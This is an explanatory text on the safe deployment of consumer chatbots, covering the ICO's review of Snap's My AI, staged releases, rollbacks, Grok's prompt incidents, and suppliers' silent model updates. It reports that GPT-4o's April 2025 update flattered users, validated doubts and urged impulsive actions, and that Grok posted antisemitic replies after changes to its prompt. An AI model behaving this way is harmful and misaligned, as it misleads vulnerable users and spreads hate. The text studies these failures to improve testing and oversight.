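Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, built its chatbot My AI on OpenAI's technology. Users could give the chatbot a name and a personality, and it kept summaries of earlier conversations. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), investigated how Snap had assessed the chatbot's risks. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) describes Snap's review in unusual detail.

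UK law requires a data protection impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to be high-risk. Snap first considered a generative AI feature in January 2023. It dated its first assessment 24 February and launched My AI for paying subscribers three days later. It dated a second version 13 April and opened My AI to all its UK users on 19 April. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK in May 2023 (ICO, *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap*, 2023).

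The law requires the assessment to cover four things, and in October 2023 the ICO provisionally found fault with Snap's work on all of them. The first is how the data will be used, and Snap had not properly explained how My AI used data for advertising or how long it kept each kind. The second is whether that use is necessary and proportionate, and Snap had not considered how a generative chatbot differed from ordinary search. The third is the risks, which Snap rated in single words without giving reasons. It had also not assessed the risks of advertising to teenagers or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The fourth is the measures against those risks. Snap wrote that the risks would be "compounded" for users aged 13 to 17, but the first two versions of the assessment contained no measures specifically for them.

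That gap mattered more because releasing My AI to subscribers first kept the audience small but also made it much younger. Between 1 March and 18 April, when only subscribers had My AI, about 35.5% of its daily UK users were aged 13 to 17. Among all of Snapchat's daily UK users, the share was about 14.5%, according to figures Snap supplied in May 2024.

In all four early versions, Snap recorded the remaining risk to teenagers as "high" and marked it as accepted. A company that reaches this conclusion must consult the ICO before it starts, which Snap did not do. Snap later said that it had judged the risk to be medium, but that someone had recorded this wrongly and nobody noticed as the mistake passed from version to version. The ICO noted some inconsistency in Snap's accounts but accepted this explanation, which a senior executive supported in a signed statement. Even on Snap's account, the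 most serious entry in the document was wrong from February to November 2023.

Snap had relied on a notice at first use to tell users not to share confidential or sensitive information. It later removed this instruction from the notice, leaving it on a support page. In its assessment, Snap gave no reason for the removal, although there was evidence that users were sharing such information.

Snap sent the ICO a fifth version on 22 November 2023. This version now traced the data step by step through Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft, which supplied advertisements. It set out seven risks, including that teenagers might rely on My AI for emotional support and become isolated. For each, Snap explained the likelihood, the severity, its countermeasures and the alternatives it had rejected. Snap also went through the fifteen principles of the UK's design code for children's services.

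To make My AI's answers suitable for teenagers, Snap used the lower of a user's stated and estimated ages. Parents could see whether their child was using the chatbot, and Snap later let them switch it off. Snap described My AI as off by default, meaning that it collected data only once someone used it. But people without a subscription could not remove it from the top of their chat list, which encouraged them to start using it.

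The ICO closed the case because Snap's fifth assessment met the legal requirements. It had threatened to stop Snap from using UK users' data for My AI until the company produced a proper assessment. The ICO did not decide that the chatbot was safe. It also made no finding on whether Snap kept data for too long, or on whether Snap was right that people would, if anything, be "more tentative" with My AI than with older services.

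In its closing statement, ICO (2024) called the investigation "a warning shot for industry" and promised to keep monitoring My AI. A cynical company could instead conclude that it can launch first and assess the risks later, since Snap ran the chatbot for almost nine months before it had an assessment that satisfied the regulator, and the case ended without an order. Still, the investigation led to a far better assessment than the four versions Snap had written before the ICO's notice, which is a good argument for outside review.

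### ChatGPT's searchable chats

ChatGPT users can create a link to a conversation and send it to others. In 2025 OpenAI added a checkbox that let search engines find the shared page. A user had to share the chat and then tick the box, so the design nominally had both a private default and a confirmation step.

That July, the magazine Fast Company found nearly 4,500 shared conversations through Google, some about intimate matters. OpenAI withdrew the option on 31 July. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called it a short-lived experiment and said it gave people too many chances to share things by accident. The company also began removing the pages from search results.

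Reviewers might have found this problem by testing the screen, but not by testing the model, whose answers were the same whether or not the box was ticked. Someone sending a chat to her sister could easily think that making it "discoverable" meant her sister could open it. Reviewers could have asked twenty people to tick the box and then explain who could now read the conversation. In a service of this size, two wrong answers would have been reason enough to stop the launch.

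The reviewers could also have compared the benefit with the worst outcome. Searchable chats might help strangers find a good recipe or a piece of code, but a person who accidentally publishes an account of her marriage can't get it back once somebody has copied it. Because the loss is hard to reverse and the benefit is fairly small, the safer choice would have been to keep chats out of search engines, or to offer the option only after showing users the public page and naming Google on the button.

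### Testing the assembled service

My AI also shows why testers need the whole service. When a user sent a question, Snap passed it to OpenAI with earlier messages, the user's age group, sometimes a city, and Snap's instructions. Snap then checked the answer against a list of terms and showed an error message if it found one. Certain questions triggered vetted information and self-help resources instead. A tester who sent the same question straight to OpenAI's model could have missed failures caused by Snap's instructions and reported others that Snap's checks would have caught.

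Official guidance has begun to distinguish an AI model from the system built around it. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) defines a model as one part of an AI system and addresses the companies that provide systems as well as those that develop them. The 2025 edition adds tests for services that accept images. One checks whether the service stays safe when a picture and a text are each harmless alone but disturbing together. In another, a tester uploads a photograph of a face and asks for the person's name and address. A team that tests its text filter and its image filter separately could easily miss both problems.

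Testers also need the real system prompt, memory settings and tools. Williams and colleagues used actual ChatGPT conversations, but mismatches with the live environment still spoiled one of their forecasts. An operator testing a new feature has less data because nobody has used the feature yet.

Long conversations need their own tests. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew longer. A tester can have a simulated user talk to the chatbot for a hundred turns, raise the same worrying subject at turns 5, 50 and 95, and compare the replies. The simulated user should also mention a fact early on that matters later. Snapchat's My AI passed only a limited number of earlier messages to its model, so a service built that way can lose a warning from the start of a conversation while the user assumes the chatbot still has it.

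The choice of test questions also matters. Jo, Park and colleagues (2025) proposed categories for sensitive queries in *Taxonomy and Analysis of Sensitive User Queries in Generative AI Search System*, drawing on their experience of running generative AI in a national-scale search engine. Because these categories come from live use, they are a useful check on questions that safety staff invent. But people use search engines and AI companions differently, so a team launching a persona would need to add its own categories.

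Kakao has changed its methods for similar reasons. According to 박, its staff used to send benchmark questions to each model and score the answers by hand. As the models and services multiplied, Kakao built its own evaluation platform, which lets it test under different controls. It also made a dataset that reflects Korean society and the nature of its services. Kakao has not reported how often a model passed the old tests and then failed inside a service, which would be the most useful number.

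Combining models can create failures that no single test reveals. Suppose a small model identifies messages about self-harm and sends them to a large model, while a cheaper model answers everything else. The small model identifies 95% of these messages. The large model answers 99% of the ones it receives well, and the cheaper model does so for 80% of the ones that reach it. Each figure may look acceptable separately, but across the whole service 1.95% of messages about self-harm get a bad answer, nearly twice the large model's 1% rate. Just over half of those failures come from the 5% of messages that went to the wrong model, so the team might gain more from improving the small model than from replacing the large one.

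### Choosing among 120 configurations

A service with four models, five features, three user groups and two languages has 4 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 120 configurations if each conversation uses one model and one feature. If users can switch each feature on or off independently, there are 32 combinations of features and 768 configurations.

If a budget of 20,000 test conversations were split equally among all 120 configurations, each would get about 167. By the usual rule of thumb, a test with no failures would then rule out only failure rates above about 1.8%. Testing only 20 configurations would give each one 1,000 conversations and lower that limit to 0.3%.

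Testers can choose those 20 so that every pair of settings occurs at least once. Software engineers call this pairwise testing and use it in the hope that most faults need only one or two particular settings to appear. Fewer than 20 wouldn't be enough, because four models and five features alone form 20 pairs. The table gives one set of 20 that covers every pair, with "unknown" for users whose age the operator doesn't know.

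| | Memory | Persona | Image editing | Public sharing | Buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Adult, Korean | Teenager, English | Unknown, Korean | Adult, English | Teenager, Korean |
| Model B | Teenager, English | Unknown, Korean | Adult, English | Teenager, Korean | Unknown, English |
| Model C | Unknown, Korean | Adult, English | Teenager, Korean | Unknown, English | Adult, Korean |
| Model D | Adult, English | Teenager, Korean | Unknown, English | Adult, Korean | Teenager, English |

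The 20 tests in the table pair each model and each feature with every user group and both languages, but none of them covers a Korean-speaking teenager using memory. The chatbot could therefore pass all 20 and still have a fault that appears only in that combination, such as garbling a remark about skipped lunches when storing it in Korean under the stricter teenage settings. Covering every combination of three settings would take at least 60 configurations, half of all those possible.

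A sensible team would start with the 20 configurations in the table and add others by judgement. It would first cover the most severe potential harm by testing memory and personas for teenagers in both languages on every model. That makes 16 configurations, of which three are already in the table, and the other 13 bring the total to 33. The team could then add the configurations that most people will use, because even a mild fault there will reach millions. It could also drop combinations that the service blocks, such as purchases by teenagers, once someone has tried a purchase from a teenager's account and confirmed that it fails.

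## Changing a live service through updates, staged release and rollback

A chatbot's memory feature may pass all 33 of those tests in March and be running on a different model by June. The service can also change while the model stays the same. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced that people could switch between two accounts in the phone apps, each with its own chats and memory. Two people who share a tablet can now keep their health information separate.

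An operator can usually return to the old version after an update, but some of the effects remain.

| What changes | Invented example | What a rollback leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A retrained version gives warmer answers | Advice that people have already followed |
| System prompt | A new line tells the chatbot to match the user's tone | Replies that it has already posted in public |
| Filter | A lower score blocks more diet plans | People who went without a harmless answer |
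| Feature | Memory starts to store health details | The stored details, until someone deletes them |
| Default setting | Search engines can find shared chats | Copies that strangers have made |
| Rule | The minimum age falls from 18 to 16 | Teenagers who have come to rely on the service |

The code that connects these parts can also change, and in July 2025 such a change caused one of the worst failures of any consumer chatbot.

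### The usual sequence

Suppose an operator wants its chatbot to sound warmer. Engineers first run offline tests, in which the new version answers a fixed set of questions and a grader compares its answers with the old version's. Employees who know the product then talk to the new version for some hours and note anything that bothers them. If both steps go well, the operator runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small random group of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of users who still have the old one. A staged release follows, perhaps to 1% of users, then 10%, then half, with a pause at each step to look for problems. If the operator finds any, even after the full release, it rolls back to the old version.

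A staged release limits how many people a bad version can reach by giving it first to a small group, which may be employees, volunteers or users in a single country. An A/B test also gives a new version to a few people, but its purpose is to find out which version is better, so the operator has to choose them at random. The early group in a staged release can differ from the wider user base, so its results can be misleading. When Snap gave My AI to subscribers first, the early audience had more than twice the usual share of teenagers.

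It helps to write down in advance what will stop the release, such as a 20% rise in conversations that a filter flags for self-harm. After weeks of work on the update, a team can easily find innocent explanations for a bad number.

Some changes can't wait for the whole sequence. Cisco, the network equipment company, sells filters that protect other companies' AI applications. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* that a simple text-matching rule against a new attack has predictable effects, so Cisco can check it against stored prompts and release it quickly. Releasing a retrained filter takes days or weeks because it may block messages it used to allow.

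### Running two versions side by side

The operator can run a new version in shadow mode before any user sees it. The old and new versions receive the same live messages, but users see only the old version's answers. Engineers then read the cases in which the two differ. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber did this with a filter for its customer-facing agents. The filter first ran on live traffic without enforcing its decisions, which let the team find legitimate requests that the filter's list of permitted topics had missed.

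Shadow mode works well for filters because a filter makes one decision at a time. It works less well for chatbots because the user replies to the old version's answer, so after one turn the new version is following a conversation it would never have had. Agents are harder still to test this way. If the task is to buy something, only one version can make the purchase, and engineers have to simulate the shop for the other. Engineers also can't learn from shadow mode whether people would like the new version or come to depend on it, because users never see its output.

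In Cisco's procedure for retrained filters, engineers run the new and current versions on a large set of prompts in a test environment, and security staff and the filter's owners review the differences. After correcting any problems they find, they run the new version in shadow mode on the live service and study the results before gradually moving customers to it. The old version is immutable, meaning it stays unchanged, and it keeps running, so engineers can roll back by redirecting traffic to it. Swanda and colleagues, who describe the procedure, don't report how many bad releases it has caught.

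Rolling back a consumer service requires more than the old model. If the operator has since rewritten the system prompt and retrained the filter, restoring only the model will produce a combination that nobody has tested. It is safer to save the model, prompt, filters and settings under one version number and restore them together. The old version may also misread user memories if the new one has saved them in a new format, so someone needs to try the rollback before the release.

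### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI followed most of this sequence when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, but still had to withdraw the new version within days of release. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people whether or not they were right. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had some 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

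The problem began in training. OpenAI trains an existing model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them on matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

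OpenAI tested the combined version, and the offline results "generally looked good", including those for behaviour. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI researchers were working on related problems.

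Some of OpenAI's own expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update because it gave the favourable results more weight than its testers' vague unease.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by which of two answers people prefer, and by how much they use the product. It had just trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, so a good score on that measure showed that the training had worked but was little evidence that the answers were good for people. A larger trial would have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

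The release started on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. A staged release that lasts about a day can catch crashes, but it is too short for anyone to notice that a chatbot keeps agreeing with users' bad ideas. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

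OpenAI made a bad decision but recovered from it quickly. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared the company's account to a good engineering report on an outage. He thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers' judgment. That seems right, though the testers' warning is much clearer in hindsight than it was in April. Staff who try five major updates in a year will feel uneasy about some that turn out to be fine.

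### What became of the promises

Of the six process changes OpenAI promised, it has published the most evidence on better offline and A/B tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the model released three months later, reported sycophancy scores from both kinds of test for the first time. On a fixed set of conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the share of sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The A/B result is stronger evidence because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and a model can learn to score well with a particular grader. OpenAI called the A/B figures preliminary and did not say how common sycophantic answers had been before.

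In an addendum to the system card that October, OpenAI added new sets of test conversations, including some on mental health and emotional reliance, and used them to compare the August version of ChatGPT's default model with an October update. In April, the company had failed to properly test this kind of update, made to a model already in service under an unchanged product name.

It is much harder for outsiders to check OpenAI's promise to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression. OpenAI reported GPT-5's sycophancy scores without naming a score that would have stopped the release. It also promised to give hands-on trials more weight, but outsiders don't attend the meetings where this would happen. OpenAI was clearly listening to specialists, since more than 170 mental health experts helped with the October update, but their help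 doesn't show that they could have blocked a release.

OpenAI had promised an opt-in "alpha" phase only "in some cases". Before launching GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the company collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, according to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). This partly fits the promise, though selected partners may use a model quite differently from someone who talks to it alone at night. The fifth promise was to test how well models follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how they should behave. The sycophancy tests cover one of the Spec's rules.

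The last promise was to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. OpenAI has kept the first part fairly well. When it made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", it announced the change and said internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy, according to a copy of the announcement that a user posted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. In February 2026 it also announced a small change to the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant. But the 28 May 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes an updated GPT-5.5 Instant as easier to read, more natural and better paced without giving any limitations or test results, so a parent or researcher learns little about how its personality changed.

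Rolling back an update restores the earlier version's faults, and users may have grown attached to them. OpenAI's rollback returned people to an earlier GPT-4o, which was milder than the April version but still sycophantic. The company meant to retire GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but kept it after users objected, and finally withdrew it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy at that point and the subject of several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions.

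### Grok's prompts

xAI's chatbot Grok answers people in public on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 in the morning Pacific time, someone changed its system prompt without permission, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that the change had got around its review process, but not who had made it, Neowin (2025) reported. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, and that it reversed the May one.

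xAI then made three promises, which appear in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review, a team would watch Grok's answers around the clock, and the company would publish its system prompts so that the public could comment on every alteration.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced this to a 7 July update to code upstream of the bot, which added a set of old instructions to the prompt. Engineers found the harmful instructions by experiment. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human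 and keep things engaging. These instructions led Grok to join in when a post was hateful. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off.

xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions over the preceding holiday weekend. PolitiFact reported that the new version told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July, before xAI had explained anything, Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI put Grok's apparent shift to the right down to the revised prompt, telling Fortune (2025) that such a change can alter behaviour quickly without a full update. xAI later blamed the older lines for the antisemitic posts. Outsiders can't tell how much each set contributed.

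The May promises left a gap that helps to explain the July incident. Willison found that the line about political correctness was missing from xAI's published prompt history, and he suggested updating that history automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Reviewing or publishing a prompt file does little good if other code can add text to it afterwards. An operator should save the final text sent to the model and have a program compare it with the approved version. This check would have flagged the change on the first message after the July update, without anyone having to judge whether the new lines were dangerous.

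OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update before release, but the tests did not measure sycophancy. Better sycophancy tests would not have prevented either of the Grok incidents. The May change bypassed xAI's review, and the July change came through code that people may not have thought of as part of the prompt. A staged release would have helped more with Grok than with GPT-4o, because anyone who reads a reply praising Hitler can see that it is wrong. If xAI had first used the new code in 1% of conversations, staff monitoring around the clock could have stopped it after a small fraction of the damage.

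In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI wrote that prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than further training does. Yet a few lines in a prompt were enough to badly degrade Grok's answers. Perhaps an instruction can bring out a bad tendency more easily than it can suppress one that training has strengthened. An operator that repairs a model with a new prompt should still plan to replace the model soon afterward, as OpenAI did when it followed a Sunday night prompt change with a replacement on Monday.

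### The numbers behind a small release

A staged release works best against failures that are common or obvious. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week. By the rule of thumb used for tests before launch, the operator needs about 300,000 users for a 95% chance of at least one case in a week. In a service with 40 million weekly users, a 1% release reaches 400,000, which is enough.

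But one case proves little, because the old version may have caused such cases as well. The useful question is whether the new version causes more. Suppose that the old rate is p and the new one is 2p, and that the operator compares two equal groups. It wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real doubling, which statisticians call 5% significance and 80% power. The number of users needed in each group is

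n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p + 2p) / p² ≈ 23.5/p

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The sum p + 2p measures how much the two rates vary by chance, and p² is the square of the gap between them. If p is one in 100,000, each group needs 2.35 million users. The 1% release has only 400,000 users, and a group that size should produce about four cases with the old version and eight with the new one. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, so the probability of detecting the doubling is only about one in five.

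The operator can detect a rise in harm more reliably, at no extra risk, by comparing the 1% with everyone else. Data from the other 39.6 million users give a fairly precise estimate of the old rate, so chance matters mainly in the small group. If the old version would produce four cases there, setting the alarm at nine or more keeps the probability of a false alarm from chance below 2.5%. A real doubling would trigger that alarm about 41% of the time. To raise this to 80%, the group has to be large enough to expect about 12 cases from the old version, which means 1.2 million users, or 3% of the service. The comparison works only if the operator picks the group at random and counts harm the same way for everybody.

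### Ways to notice sooner

A longer trial is the simplest remedy. If the risk of harm were independent from week to week, observing 400,000 people for three weeks would provide about as much evidence as observing 1.2 million for one. The actual gain is smaller because the same vulnerable person may account for several cases. A longer trial also reveals harms that develop slowly. A man who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day probably started with less, and a two-day trial would have ended before the problem appeared.

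A staged release limits the harm from a bad update, but it also delays updates that protect people. If the update doubles the harm, three weeks at 1% will cause about 12 extra cases, while a full release would cause 400 in its first week. If the update halves the harm, every week of delay leaves nearly 200 cases that the company could have prevented.

Operators can also count a warning sign that is more common than the harm itself. If one user in 1,000 each week gets a reply that encourages them to stop taking a medicine, detecting a doubling of that rate takes only 23,500 users in each group. With 400,000 in each, the operator could detect a rise of a little over a fifth. Most users who get such a reply will come to no harm, but if the sign becomes more common, the harm probably will too. The operator has to measure the sign reliably and choose one that tracks the harm, because even plentiful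 data can mislead, as OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings did.

Developers can do some testing without exposing users to a new model. OpenAI, for example, replays past conversations by having the new model write the replies. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by at least half, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 changes, while OpenAI's older tests on deliberately difficult prompts got seven right. Across all 20 kinds, though, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming that nothing would change. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The method also replays only one answer at a time, so it can't follow a user whose ideas grow stranger because the chatbot keeps agreeing.

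An operator that monitors many harms will get false alarms. If it uses 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will go off in 64% of harmless updates. If every alarm cancels a release, staff will soon look for ways to ignore them. It makes more sense to pause the release while somebody reads the conversations behind the alarm, and to reserve automatic rollback for a few severe harms. For those, the operator might accept more false alarms in order to detect harm faster. If it looks only for increases and tolerates a one in five chance of a false alarm, the number of users needed in each group falls from 2.35 million to about 850,000.

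Expert testers can notice problems that no existing test measures. A tester who spends a day with a chatbot won't see a one-in-100,000 event, but she may well notice that it praised all her ideas, including the bad ones. A veto would let her stop the release on that basis. To keep vetoes from blocking every update, the operator could ask her to describe the pattern and give ten examples, then hold the update until someone has measured how common it is. In April 2025, this would have turned the impression that the model was "slightly off" into a question OpenAI could answer in a day or two.

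### An experiment with checked upgrades

Companies rarely publish the updates they stopped, so there is little direct evidence on how much these checks help. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison with a robot arm in a physics simulator. The arm had three skills (grasping, aligning and placing objects), each in a replaceable software module. For each skill, the researchers made six good upgrades and eight faulty ones. Some faulty upgrades requested more permissions than before, and others worked well most of the time but behaved more aggressively or were harder to stop.

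One experiment compared three policies over six rounds of upgrades and was repeated 15 times. One system never upgraded, and another installed every new version immediately. The third checked each version for compatibility, tested it in isolation, ran it in shadow mode, monitored it after activation and rolled it back if necessary.

| Result in the final round | No upgrades | Unchecked | Checked |
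|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The safety result is large and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). How much the checks reduce the benefit of upgrading is less clear. Qin and colleagues describe the checked system as keeping most of that benefit, but in this table it kept about a quarter, gaining 1.9 percentage points over never upgrading while the unchecked system gained 7.4. The difference in completed tasks between the checked and unchecked systems could still be due to chance (p = 0.094), and the researchers acknowledge that 15 repetitions were too few to settle it.

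No single stage was enough. The first compatibility checks stopped 18 of the 24 faulty versions and left the rest to later stages. Of the regressions found in testing, 40% appeared only in the shadow run, including every case in which a new version kept retrying a failed action. In separate trials, Qin and colleagues disturbed upgrades that were already active, for instance by adding noise to the sensors, and rollback restored a safe state about 80% of the time. A failure rate of about one in five is high for a final safeguard, especially in a simulator that can reset the world instantly. A consumer service needs a fallback for when rollback fails, such as switching off the whole feature, as xAI did with Grok.

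A robot arm is very different from a chatbot with 40 million users, because it doesn't have users it could flatter and a program can check whether it has put the block in the right place. More importantly, Qin and colleagues designed the faults themselves, to break the kinds of compatibility that their checks measured. The April version of GPT-4o had a fault that no check in OpenAI's process measured, and the update passed. A more informative experiment would apply a fixed set of checks to real updates from companies, including ones they later withdrew, to find which ones the checks would have stopped.

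## When the model belongs to another company

An operator can test, stage and roll back only the changes it knows about. If it rents a model, the supplier makes some of the changes. The supplier runs the model on its own computers, receives each user's message from the operator and sends back an answer. It can retrain the model, put a new filter in front of it or switch it off, and the operator's safety review may then describe a product its users no longer get.

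Customers of the AI developer Anthropic lost access to a new model in June 2026. The company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from the model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everybody.

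Fable 5 returned on 1 July under the same name but with a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the filter blocks a reported method of bypassing the safeguards in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A platform that had reviewed Fable 5 in its first three days would have needed to test it again in July.

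A supplier can also end a contract. On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought, and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI says in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that this 76-day notice was the longest its contract provided. It also withheld future models from Cursor in the meantime.

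### Finding the version behind the name

A platform that wants to know whether its rented model has changed can start with the supplier's public documents. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how much a platform could learn from them. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see but that the company doesn't publicly disclose. The change can be a new filter, even if the model stays the same.

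Their August study covers nine developers that offer their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It also covers seven hosts, which run models for other businesses: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate. One researcher scored the developers on 29 questions, using safety reports, changelogs, withdrawal schedules, terms of service and the models' technical interfaces. The other then checked whether the evidence supported the scores.

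The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Cohere had 22 points but a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI, because two questions about chatbots did not apply to Cohere.

| What the company does in public | Companies |
|---|---|
| Gives its models dated or versioned names | 9 of 9 |
| Documents a fixed version that customers can choose | 5 of 9 |
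| Lists which version each general name points to | 2 of 9 |
| Keeps a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact version behind its own chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Names the exact version it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders match the model they are using to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Links its usage policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |

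Most of these companies publish serious safety results, but a customer can't confirm that the results describe the model it rents. OpenAI's GPT-5 report, for example, gives scores for "gpt-5-main", while customers can rent "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't connect the two names. Anthropic was the only company to get a point for naming the exact version it evaluated, but Abraham and Bucknall call this partial because some of its results come from other internal versions.

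General model names are especially risky for a platform because the model can change while the name stays the same. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. There are many changelogs, but they cover launches and prices much better than changes in behaviour. Only three or four of the nine companies (the paper gives both figures) describe behaviour changes to existing models.

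When a company rents a model through a host, the host can also affect how the model behaves. Azure applies a content filter that OpenAI's own service lacks, so GPT-5 can behave differently on Azure. The numerical precision at which a host runs a model can also affect its answers, and Together AI was the only host to disclose this for each model. Six of the seven hosts met three of the four criteria for hosts, and Fireworks AI met two.

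Six of the 29 questions are about withdrawal, including the minimum notice in days and whether old and new versions overlap. Abraham and Bucknall report the answers only as part of the totals, but some suppliers publish their terms. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised ones, but may retire previews with as little as two weeks' notice. It can shorten any of these periods because of safety or compliance concerns. On 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, without listing them as specialised or explaining the shorter period.

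In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Every retirement it announced from January to November 2026 came with 60 to 62 days' notice, but two of those announced in 2025 came with about six months. A platform that planned for six months' notice would now have about a third of the time it expected.

A major limitation of the study, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they could not see model weights, hidden system prompts or the rules that route requests between models. They therefore can't say how often suppliers make silent updates, and a low score is not evidence that a company has made any. They collected most of their evidence around May 2026, and Meta restricted access to its service for part of the study. A large platform may also learn more under a private contract than the public can.

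Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers to replace vague legal phrases such as "material change". A supplier would have to repeat the full safety evaluation if a change shifts a model's capabilities or refusals beyond a set threshold, or adds a dangerous ability. It would have to update its documents if the model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts drift too far. If it changes a component such as a filter, a system prompt or a routing rule, it would have to log the change publicly within a fixed time. They also want legal protection for good-faith testing, because six of the nine companies have terms that restrict it or could be read as restricting it.

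The component trigger would help platforms most, since a supplier always knows when it has replaced a filter. The other two triggers depend on thresholds that nobody has set, and the paper's numbers are only illustrations. A supplier could also train its model to respond consistently to the fixed prompts even as its behaviour on other prompts changes.

### The Seoul meeting

South Korean platforms raised the same problem with their suppliers at a meeting in Seoul on 22 July 2026, three weeks after Fable 5 returned. The science ministry announced the meeting, and the Platform Self-Regulatory Body, a forum of companies and government set up in 2022, hosted it. Kim (2026), in *Government, Platforms, and Global AI Companies Gather in One Place*, lists Kakao, the second-hand marketplace Karrot, the fashion shop Musinsa and four other platforms, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, but not NAVER.

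According to *플랫폼 기업 AI 활용 확대, 다양한 리스크 자율규율 검토* (박수형, 2026), the participants named unannounced version changes and supply interruptions as major risks. Kim adds billing changes and the retirement of old versions. A price rise can become a safety problem if it leads a platform to send more requests to a cheaper model it has tested less.

The two sides agreed to share medium- and long-term roadmaps and to keep working on guidelines for advance notice. They also discussed basic principles for deciding whether the platform or the model's supplier is responsible when a service fails, though neither article describes those principles. Without them, the platform could tell a user harmed by a bad answer that the model was at fault, while the supplier could say the platform had misused it.

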